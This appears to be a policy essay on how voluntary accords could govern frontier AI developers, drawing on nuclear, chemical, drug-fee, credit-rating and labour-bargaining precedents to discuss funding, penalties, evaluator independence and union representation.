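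From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify their management systems. This was a useful experiment because it improved detection without adding much of a penalty. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The certifiers checked management systems, not emissions, so a company could pass without polluting less. The White House Accord's auditors have a similarly narrow task.

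### How a weak accord can survive

Responsible Care is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo outside audits. By the council's own figures, members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45% since 2017, while those of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%.

Barnett and King offer a plausible explanation for why Responsible Care has lasted. They found that the damage one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry set up the programme. Members thus got valuable protection from each other's mistakes, whether or not they polluted less. That protection could also reduce the pressure on them to improve. King and Lenox call the programme a "smoke screen" because it made careful companies harder for outsiders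 to tell from careless ones.

Many other industries have similar accords in the form of multi-stakeholder initiatives, bodies in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, agree on standards for business. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began by trying to improve these bodies, reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) after a decade of research and concluded that "this grand experiment has failed". MSI Integrity accepts that they can be important places for learning and building trust, but not that they protect people from abuses or get victims compensation, according to the passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs*.

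*Rethinking MSIs*, a reply published by the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, warned against abandoning these initiatives too quickly. It pointed out that the pandemic had just exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance, so governments were not obviously a reliable replacement. That argument is fair for countries where the state is weak or corrupt, but it is a weaker defense of a voluntary body in a country whose government could regulate the same companies and prefers not to.

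An AI accord could easily end up in the same position. If it reassured the public whenever a model misbehaved, companies would want to keep it even if it never changed how they trained their models.

### Money that does not depend on yearly goodwill

INPO spends about $110 million a year, most of it from members' dues. Each member's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has, so members don't have to negotiate their shares every year. But the board approves the total annually, and most directors are chief executives of the companies that pay. INPO has lasted more than 45 years without complete financial independence from those companies.

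The arrangement may still have made INPO cheaper to run. Its budget was already $99 million in 2010, so it has fallen by roughly a quarter after inflation. This isn't clear evidence that the companies have underfunded it, because there are fewer reactors now and plants that perform well need less attention. A body with stricter members to supervise might have had more trouble.

Ireland's pacts were vulnerable because the government's contribution depended on a strong economy. It had paid for wage restraint mainly with tax cuts and, later, higher public spending, which was easy during the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s. When the property market crashed in 2008, tax revenue collapsed and the government had nothing left to offer. In 2009 it put a new levy on public employees' pay to help cover their pensions, and then asked for further cuts.

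The most useful lesson is to settle payments for several years at a time. Governments refill the Montreal Protocol's fund every three years, and five-year agreements set the fees drug companies pay the US medicines regulator. A longer period protects recipients from a single bad budget or an angry donor, but not from an economic depression. The US AI Safety Institute had no such protection. In June 2025, less than two years after its launch, the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its focus.

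### A cost of leaving

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. Their insurer is a large part of the reason. It expects its members either to belong to INPO or to show that they have arranged equivalent supervision, and none has ever tried the second option. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO would risk losing coverage it legally needs.

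Nobody had to sue the company or persuade the other members to punish themselves. This solves the problem in the six-firm example, where the other firms would rather keep the fund going than wreck it. The insurer has its own reason to enforce the rule, because it pays for the damage when a plant fails.

A company that left Responsible Care also had to leave its trade association and lose a powerful lobbyist. This kept companies in the programme but did not make them follow it. The association was afraid to expel members who did nothing, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

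Irish employers could leave the national pay agreement much more easily. Talks between the government and the public-sector unions broke down in early December 2009, and the government cut public pay by at least 5% in its budget a few days later. At the end of the month, the main employers' organisation withdrew from the agreement on private-sector pay. It faced no fine, and its members could keep bargaining with their own workers. The system ended within a few weeks, after 22 years and seven national agreements. A smaller deal in 2010 covered only the public sector.

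The Bangladesh Accord falls between these cases because its brands were bound for its term but could refuse to renew. The closest equivalent for AI would be something developers need that only members can get, such as insurance, cloud computing, government contracts or warnings about other companies' incidents. Withholding warnings from non-members would be the easiest of these to arrange, but also the least wise.

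### Fixed dates for renegotiation

Most of the Irish programmes ran for about three years, so each side had a chance to change terms that no longer suited it without breaking the agreement. A permanent wage formula would not have survived, because the main problem in 1987 was unemployment, but by the late 1990s employers were worried about a shortage of workers.

An end date can also weaken an accord. If six firms know which round will be the last, they have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so each will cheat. Because they can all foresee this, they have less reason to pay in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The usual remedy is to make renewal the default. The International Accord on garment factories renews automatically after its first three years, so the parties have a date for changing the rules but do not expect the accord to end.

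This condition has the weakest support of the six. INPO has no date on which its members must decide whether to continue, although it updates its standards regularly. The Wassenaar agreement had no expiry date either. Dutch unions and employers already had a permanent body, the Labour Foundation, where they met whether or not there was a crisis. It usually held talks with the government every spring and autumn. Regular meetings seem to serve much the same purpose as fixed dates. Ireland's timetable did not help in 2009, when the parties had agreed new pay terms only a year earlier and the economy changed faster than their schedule allowed.

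AI changes faster than wages or reactors, so a three-year term would probably be too long for technical rules. It would be more practical to fix the seats, payments and penalties for several years and review the tests every few months.

### How the AI arrangements of 2026 compare

The federal government also has an arrangement, separate from the White House Accord, for testing models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Officials can take up to a month to examine a model under the voluntary framework from Trump's executive order of 2 June (Newsday, 2026).

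The framework was still confidential in September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders don't know what a company has agreed to do, so they can't notice if it stops. Officials could notice, but they might have political reasons to stay silent.

The table scores five arrangements and uses INPO for comparison. "Partly" covers a condition that exists only in a weak or temporary form.

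| Arrangement | Threat of something worse | Quick detection | Penalty above the gain | Secure money | Cost of leaving | Fixed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the NRC and the insurer | Mostly | Yes | No |
| White House Accord | Partly | Partly | No | No common fund | No | Partly |
| Federal testing before release | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | None public |
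| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | None public |
| Planned Standards Authority | Partly | Not yet known | No | Not yet known | No | Not yet known |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | No | No | No | No common fund | No | Yes |

The threat of government intervention is real but inconsistent. Democrats will control Congress from January, and many of them want to regulate AI, but Trump can veto their bills. His administration showed in June that it could block a model overnight with export controls. But it acted without clear rules, and a company can't avoid punishment by behaving well if it doesn't know what triggers it. The nuclear operators knew much better what would make the NRC intervene.

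The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI do best at detecting broken promises. They see far more than an outside tester could, and they may publish what they find, within limits. A company that suddenly removed METR would attract a lot of attention, which is a modest deterrent. METR also has its own funding. But if an evaluator found that a company had broken its promises, there would be no automatic consequences.

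The White House Accord's last deadline is 31 January 2027, and it has no date for renegotiation after that. The UN Dialogue has a firm date for its second session, May 2027, which will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital technology. But governments have promised so little in the Dialogue that they have almost no commitments to break.

No AI arrangement has a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and the chemical industry's record makes this the most worrying gap. If skipping a month of safety tests let a developer release its model before a rival, the extra revenue might far exceed any fine the companies would agree to in advance. An insurer or regulator could impose a larger penalty than the companies would impose on each other, as happened in the nuclear industry.

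The Standards Authority has the best chance to fix this early, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to launch it. The companies could ask insurers to base premiums on its audit results, and commit to reporting serious violations to a federal agency, as INPO does. Both steps would be easier to agree on now, while none of the three knows which will fail an audit first.

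## Whether companies can pay without gaining control

If the planned Standards Authority ever reports a developer to a federal agency, it may be reporting one of the companies that pay its staff. Any shared body that depends on industry money would have this problem. Governments could pay instead, but they have spent little on this work so far, and the companies have far more money than the work requires.

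### How small the sums are

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The company forecasts in International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* total $720 billion to $760 billion. A 0.1% levy on $740 billion would raise $740 million. The table compares the companies' spending with the cost of five shared safety efforts, converting pounds at $1.33.

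| Body | Budget | Source of the money | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total since 2023 | Companies and philanthropists | 7 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | British taxpayers | About an hour |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total | Governments, companies and philanthropists | About 25 minutes |
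| US federal testing centre | Up to $10 million a year | American taxpayers | 7 minutes |
| Wallsten's proposed institute | $12 million a year | An endowment | About 9 minutes |

The $740 million would pay for all five about five times over.

Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), plans to give the UK institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million it budgeted for 2025/26. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the three years to March 2030, the extra money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year.

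The AI Safety Fund is nearly the opposite. In December 2025 it announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum now plans to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow research projects.

Companies pay much more for evaluators they choose themselves. Anthropic's reported deal with Accenture works out at $200 million a year, 20 times the budget of the federal testing centre.

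Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, and their investors are unhappy about it, so the $740 billion is not spare cash. But four companies that can find $740 billion between them can find another 0.1%, so the difficulty lies in the terms of payment.

### Ways to raise the money

Donations are the quickest to arrange because they need no law or formula. The Alignment Project raised its money this way, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project's selection process gives donors little obvious control. AISI staff cut more than 800 applications to 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. But OpenAI decides whether to give again, so programme staff who hope for another donation have a reason to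 avoid displeasing it.

Some donations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's offer to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, come as credits for using the donor's models. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, and they can be spent only with that developer. This restriction matters little to scientists looking for new viruses, but an evaluator that relied on credits couldn't use them to pay staff or test a rival's model.

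Membership dues are steadier. Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and representatives of the members sit on its board, according to the forum's *Our mission*. Its *Membership* lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This arrangement is sensible for an industry association but would be a poor one for an auditor, because the companies under audit would set its budget. The AI Safety Fund moved somewhat closer to this arrangement when the forum took over its management.

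A fee for each review charges the developers whose models need reviewing. Thomas would make limited use of such fees, charging anyone who resubmits a failed open-weight model for the new test. Fees would be an unreliable main income for an AI tester, since half a dozen developers might submit 20 models one year and eight the next. They also give the tester a reason to please developers if those developers can choose another tester.

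Most of the money in Thomas's plan would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power. They would pass the cost on to their customers, so foreign developers and users of open-weight models on American servers would contribute too. The self-regulatory body would propose its own budget and the government supervisor would approve it. The law would set the levy's minimum and maximum as percentages of spending on computing.

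If customers spend $500 billion a year on computing and the law limits the levy to between 0.02% and 0.1% of that spending, it would raise between $100 million and $500 million a year. A customer with a $1 million bill would pay between $200 and $1,000. A hostile supervisor could cut the budget to $100 million but no lower. No single developer could threaten to stop paying, because the money would come from thousands of customers.

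The main problem in designing the levy is deciding what to tax. Google trains models on its own chips in its own data centres, so there is no bill to tax, and the law would have to put a price on computing that a company supplies to itself. A broad levy would also charge a university for running climate models, and it would charge careless and careful AI developers the same amount if their bills were the same. These faults are tolerable at such low rates, but only Congress can create the levy, which is a bigger obstacle.

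A testing body funded by general taxation doesn't depend on companies for money, but politicians can still influence it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the federal testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, in which case taxpayers would be funding a body that companies still controlled. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

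Congress may raise the budget, but has not agreed by how much. In June a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that a bill Obernolte hopes to pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Congress would have to appropriate any authorised money separately before it could be spent.

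Philanthropists can fund work that embarrasses both governments and companies, as long as they stay interested. Wallsten warns that a body with one main donor can fail when that donor leaves, and cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as a body that depends on one. Philanthropists can also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a backer of the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round.

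An institution with an endowment doesn't have to request funding every year, but the endowment has to be large. At a spending rate of 4% a year, Wallsten's institute would need $300 million, and one the size of the UK AI Security Institute would need about $2 billion. Three years of the 0.1% contribution would cover the $2 billion.

Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta has put in $280 million, with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust protects the board from sudden cuts, but if it needs more money every few years, the board still has reason to worry about what Meta will think when funds run low. A true endowment would give the board more independence, although the founders would still choose its first members, and Wallsten thinks their influence is strongest at that point.

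### What drug companies get for their fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees for more than 30 years, and it negotiates the terms with them. In the 1980s companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug. They still opposed fees, partly because they expected Congress to cut the FDA's funding by the same amount. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 therefore let the FDA collect fees only if Congress kept up its own spending on drug review. In return for the fees, the FDA promised to meet review deadlines.

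The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate with the drug industry's trade associations over fees, staff and deadlines, and send the result to Congress. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to consult patient and consumer groups regularly during the talks and publish minutes of its meetings with the industry, but those groups don't bargain over the deal. The current law runs until September 2027, and the next set of recommendations is due in Congress in January.

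The FDA charged about $4.7 million for a drug application with clinical data in fiscal year 2026. Application fees bring in only about a fifth of its fee revenue, and yearly charges on drugs already on the market supply the rest, so the FDA's income doesn't vary much with the number of applications. A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it.

Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Harvard, found that the FDA's fee income grew from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–97 to $820 million a year in 2013–17. By 2018, fees covered about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. They now cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on regulating human medicines.

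The typical time from application to approval did fall, from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, according to Darrow and colleagues. Fees made it possible to hire hundreds of reviewers, but review times had started falling before 1992. A 2003 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded that review times depended on the number of staff, not the source of their pay. If that is right, Congress could have achieved the same speed by using taxes to pay for the extra reviewers.

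The evidence on safety is mixed:

- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. This is a small difference, based on few withdrawals.
- A 2014 study in Health Affairs followed drugs for up to 16 years. It estimated that 26.7% of those approved after the law would be withdrawn or receive the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 21.2% of earlier ones.
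- Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the authors made corrections but stood by their main finding.
- Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the harm from unsafe drugs was about 56,000 years.

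On this evidence, the fees were probably good for patients overall, and the deadlines were the more dangerous part of the agreement. A reviewer who still has doubts about a drug a week before the deadline has to choose between approving it and missing a target that the agency promised the industry.

The industry also influenced how the FDA could spend the fees. Under the first two versions of the law, they could pay for reviewing drugs before approval but not for monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress loosened this limit in 2002 and removed most of what remained in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to increase the risk of heart attacks. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2022 that the law's renewals had gone well beyond fees, lowering standards of evidence and giving companies a larger part in the FDA's decisions.

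An AI regulator could copy the yearly charges and the protection for public funding, but it should be much more careful about deadlines. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still can't go on sale, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the federal testing centre was late. Companies would get the deadlines, which seem to have done the most harm in the drug bargain, and the testing centre would lack the FDA's power to refuse approval, which limited that harm.

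There are also hundreds of drug companies but only about five frontier developers. If one of five equal payers leaves, the institution loses a fifth of its budget.

### When the customer chooses the judge

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. The Council on Foreign Relations experts consider this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

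Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, which lets researchers see the effect of charging them. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

The damage became obvious with mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by thousands of home loans. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion was most favorable. According to the commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and a housing bubble contributed to the downgrades, along with the way the agencies were paid.

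Drug companies pay the FDA too, but they can't take a rejected drug to a more agreeable agency. This difference probably matters more than who pays. AI developers are more like the banks, since they can choose among METR, Accenture and others.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to change this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of these factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories then cut pollution.

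The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that the central pool would work without the repeat measurements. A second auditor can also remeasure pollution in an afternoon, while checking whether an evaluator missed a model's ability to deceive would take much longer. Even so, this is better evidence than AI governance usually has, and it supports Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund.

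### Keeping industry money out of the standards

The Council on Foreign Relations experts would split the work into three parts, each with separate organisations and funding. The first part is writing the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and AI companies could not fund it. The companies would pay for the second part, shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which already runs common benchmarks. Institutions with a record of working in the public interest would do the third part, the evaluations. The experts suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group.

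The plan has a practical advantage because writing standards is much cheaper than testing models. A standards group the size of Wallsten's institute would cost about $12 million a year, which a few foundations or a small public grant could cover. Industry could pay for engineers and computing, which make up most of the cost. The experts are less specific about who would pay the evaluators. A central pool like the one in Gujarat would fit their plan better than direct contracts with developers.

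The three parts would still affect each other. If companies build the testing tools, they can influence what is easy to measure, and the standards group may end up requiring whatever the tools can already test. Publishing the tools' code would help outsiders notice this, as would giving the standards group a small budget to commission tests that the industry hasn't built.

The second half of the remedy is to tie money to access. Developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations experts want each company to promise several years of both payments and access in the same agreement, including access to models it uses only in-house. They hope this will prevent a company from quietly withdrawing either.

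### What a payer could still withhold

A joint agreement would make a company's withdrawal visible but would not prevent it. An agreement that tied payment to access could make matters worse, because a company that wanted to get rid of its evaluator could cancel both at once. The agreement should therefore require a company that refuses access to keep paying. Otherwise the evaluator would lose its income just when it had grounds to complain, and it might accept partial access to avoid a dispute.

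The threat from renewal is the easiest to reduce. When the drug-fee law was about to expire in 2017, the FDA faced having to send layoff notices to about 5,000 employees, so neither the agency nor Congress could easily hold out for better terms. Five AI developers could sign five-year commitments that end in different years, so that only a fifth of the budget would be up for renewal at any time. A reserve of one year's spending would let the evaluator lose a payer without dismissing anyone. A levy would be safer still if it continued at the old rate until legislators changed it, because developers, unlike the garment brands, could not escape it by declining to renew.

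Staff are harder to protect. The companies can lend engineers and call them back, or hire the evaluator's best people at salaries it can't match. The Council on Foreign Relations experts want to make evaluation a career of its own, with scholarships in exchange for service and rules on conflicts of interest. But the pull of industry can be strong even in an established profession. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the FDA's cancer and blood-disease reviewers from 2001 to 2010 and found that 15 of the 26 who left later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The numbers are small, and a move to industry doesn't prove that a reviewer was lenient. However, an AI evaluator would draw on a much smaller group of people, many of whom hold shares in the companies they would test.

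A financial penalty cannot guarantee that a developer will give an evaluator access. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue pays five years of contributions in advance, at $20 million a year, and forfeits the full $100 million if it shuts the evaluator out. It takes in that much revenue in less than two days. If refusing access let it release a model a week before a rival, the forfeit would be a minor expense.

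METR has already solved the funding part of the problem, since it raises its own money and no developer can cut its budget. Anthropic and OpenAI could still end its access to their models. The EU's AI Office can test a model without the developer's consent, but no federal law gives an American evaluator a comparable right.

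## Who represents affected groups where unions are weak

METR can criticise a developer without losing its income, but the people at risk from AI did not choose METR and cannot replace it. An evaluator can tell them how dangerous a model is, but it has no right to decide how much danger they should accept or what they should get in return. Someone has to negotiate those terms for them, as unions did in the garment, Irish and Dutch accords.

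### Why unions usually had the seat

A union signs agreements on behalf of people who chose to join it. Members elect its leaders and can vote them out, and their dues pay for lawyers and economists who can check an employer's claims. If talks fail, members can stop work, which costs the employer money from the first day.

Employers also benefit from negotiating with a union, because a union can usually get its members to keep a deal. If a charity signed instead, the people it claimed to speak for could reject the deal, and the company would get nothing in return for its concessions.

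Few US employees now belong to a union. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026), 10.0% were members in 2025, half the 1983 share. Membership was 32.9% in the public sector but only 5.9% in the private sector. In finance it was 0.8%, so fewer than one in 100 employees would have a union to sign an accord on how banks use AI. The bureau has no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, but the gap is too small to change these figures much.

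The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* puts average union density in its mostly rich member countries at 15%, down from 30% in 1985. The table also includes figures for Italy, Germany and France from worker-participation.eu, a website on European labour relations. Its figures for Britain come from the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026).

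| Country | Share of employees in a union, latest figure |
|---|---|
| Iceland | 90% |
| Sweden and Denmark | More than 60% |
| Italy | 30.2% |
| United Kingdom | 22.4% (12.1% in the private sector) |
| OECD average | 15% |
| Germany | 14.1% |
| France | 10.1% |
| United States | 10.0% (5.9% in the private sector) |
| Estonia | 5.6% |

Membership rates understate what unions can do in some countries. French unions have few members but, according to worker-participation.eu, have repeatedly mobilised workers for mass action. Across the OECD, about a third of employees work under a collective agreement, more than double the share who belong to a union, because many agreements also cover non-members.

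Few of these agreements deal with AI, though. In a 2024 survey for UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector unions, only about a fifth of the trade unionists who replied had an agreement that covered it. People already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower.

### Whom unions leave out

Unions also want different things from AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that electricians' and plumbers' unions have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centre construction, which brings their members work. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, are trying to keep driverless taxis and lorries off the road unless a human safety operator is on board.

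Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, sees the unions as more united than that. She told Mueller, a reporter at the news site Semafor, that the labour movement was "the only organized force left in the country" that could rebalance power over AI. Her federation debated data centres at its convention and opposed a moratorium on them, but asked their owners to pay their fair share, limit their use of water and electricity, and hire union workers. That is a reasonable compromise among unions, but residents who don't want the data centre at all would need someone else to represent them.

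Some unions also have ties to the developers. Moschos's *Business–labour cooperation and long-term competitiveness in the age of AI* describes training partnerships between North America's Building Trades Unions and both OpenAI and Microsoft, and between the American Federation of Teachers and Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The three companies promised the teachers' union $23 million for a training academy. The union has since backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so the money has not obviously stopped it from speaking out, but leading a fight over one of those companies' safety records would be awkward for it.

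Many people affected by AI have no employer to bargain with. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study for Virginia's legislature that estimated growing demand from data centres could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity costs. In West London, where data centres helped use up the grid's spare capacity, some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. An electricians' union has good reason to support new data centres, and it has no duty to the people who pay the electricity bills or wait for homes.

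Marciniak also describes research on freelancers, who lost work and income after the release of ChatGPT and the main image generators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026) leaves out the self-employed, so freelancers do not appear in the American union figures.

Catastrophic risks raise a further problem because nobody knows in advance who the victims would be. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, nearly everyone would be affected, and no organisation has a membership that broad.

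### Five tests for a substitute

The features that made unions useful can serve as tests for anyone who offers to take their place:

- **Authorisation:** Did the affected people choose this representative, or at least agree to it?
- **Accountability:** Can they remove it if it does the job badly?
- **Resources:** Can it pay for its own staff and experts?
- **Independence:** Can it oppose the companies and the government without losing its money or its seat?
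- **Power:** Can it refuse a deal, or impose a cost on a party that ignores it?

Once negotiation starts, a representative most needs the power to refuse terms. Without it, even an otherwise well-qualified representative depends on the other side's goodwill. But this power is also dangerous in the hands of a group that the affected people haven't authorised and can't hold to account, because the group could block a useful agreement for reasons those people don't share.

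### Bargaining for a whole industry

The most obvious remedy for weak unions is to give workers more bargaining power. In November 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* argued that policymakers who focus on AI are neglecting labour reform, and examined two ways to do this. The first is sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates with many employers at once and the agreement covers the whole industry. The second is an industry standards board, where worker and employer representatives join officials to recommend or set minimum standards.

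Federal labour law stops states from creating their own bargaining systems for most private employees. The Economic Policy Institute, a progressive think tank, wants Congress to lift this restriction for multi-employer bargaining over AI. Its paper *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* also recommends broader reforms such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions.

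Sherer and McNicholas (2026), in *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*, explain that union members help shape a sectoral agreement through their union's votes. On a standards board, by contrast, a governor or another politician usually picks the workers' representatives.

Massachusetts has begun to try sectoral bargaining with Uber and Lyft drivers, whom federal labour law does not treat as employees. Once 5% of drivers sign up with a union, the state must give the union the other drivers' contact details. With signatures from 25%, the union can represent every driver in the state, and the companies must bargain with it. The state must approve any agreement, which then applies to all drivers and companies.

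The state certified the App Drivers Union in May 2026, so it is too early for results. One weakness is that up to three-quarters of the drivers could have a representative they never signed for. But the procedure doesn't require an employer, so a state could adapt it for freelance illustrators or households near a data centre.

Minnesota has the best example of a working standards board. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Nursing Home Workforce Standards Board* (2026) lists nine seats, three each for workers, employers and state commissioners. When the board voted on minimum wages, the employer members abstained and the other six passed the rule, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Since 10 September 2026, nursing homes have had to pay every worker at least $19 an hour, and certified nursing assistants at least $22.50. Unions had asked for $25 for everyone. The board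 expected slightly more than half of the state's nursing home workers to get a pay rise.

The employers also fought the board in court. LeadingAge Minnesota and a partner organisation sued in March and lost in August, according to LeadingAge Minnesota's *Federal Court Dismisses Nursing Home Workforce Standards Board Lawsuit* (2026). Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Upholds Minnesota's Nursing Home Workforce Standards Board* (2026) reports that the judge rejected an antitrust claim and several constitutional ones. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to agree on standards without an antitrust suit, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge, and this board was backed by a state law.

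California's fast-food council has a similar structure. It has four members representing workers, four representing businesses and a neutral chair, and it can set standards for pay and safety. But when CalMatters reported on it in May 2026, it had not met for over a year. The chair had left for another state job, and Governor Gavin Newsom had not replaced him. State law requires at least two meetings a year but doesn't make anyone responsible for enforcing this. The workers' main gain, a $20 minimum wage, came from the political deal that created the council.

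Minnesota's three commissioners hold their seats because of their jobs, so one resignation could not stop that board in the same way. Sherer and McNicholas also credit its dedicated staff, a clear process for turning its decisions into state rules, and a role for workers in enforcement. In Detroit, 150 workers in an industry can petition for a board, according to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025). This right helps workers start a board, but California's workers would have needed a way to restart one.

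In The Progressive's *How Union Bargaining Can Buoy Affordability* (2026), two researchers estimate that changing federal law to introduce sectoral bargaining would raise the share of American workers under a union contract from 11% to 29%. They work with a group that favours the change, and they say the exact number is uncertain. Even at 29%, most workers would have no union contract.

Neither approach would by itself put workers in charge of an AI testing body, but a sectoral agreement for hospitals could require every hospital to buy AI only from developers that give a common evaluator access. This would create some of the powerful customers that an enforceable AI contract currently lacks.

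### A seat beside employers and the government

Australia has created a forum specifically for AI at work, with seats for government, employers and unions. HRD's *Government moves to rein in workplace AI* reports that the AI Employment and Workplaces Forum includes the head of the national union federation and the chief executives of three big business groups. It will meet at least three times a year to discuss how employers adopt AI, whether workers share the gains, and whether existing laws are adequate.

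Australian unions are well resourced and independent because their members' dues fund them. But Workplace Relations Minister Amanda Rishworth ruled out giving them a veto over AI in workplaces. Unions had asked for six months' notice of job cuts caused by AI, and an employer who opposes that idea can attend every meeting of the forum without ever agreeing to it. The forum may still be useful if the government uses what it learns there to legislate. Rishworth has commissioned a review of gaps in the law and has not ruled out new regulation.

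Singapore's unions have regularly taken part in economic policymaking for decades, and the government is now using the same system for AI. Moschos reports that the National Trades Union Congress launched AI-Ready SG in 2026 to train workers, help companies redesign jobs and match people with vacancies. The system can produce binding results. After unions, employers and officials agreed on a ladder of minimum wages for cleaners, the government made paying those wages a condition of a cleaning company's licence in 2014.

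The wage ladder, however, became binding because the government agreed to it. The union congress has close ties to the party that has governed Singapore since 1959, and the country's last legal strike was in 1986. This arrangement works well for training, where everyone's interests roughly match, but it would represent workers poorly in a dispute with the government, such as one over how officials use AI.

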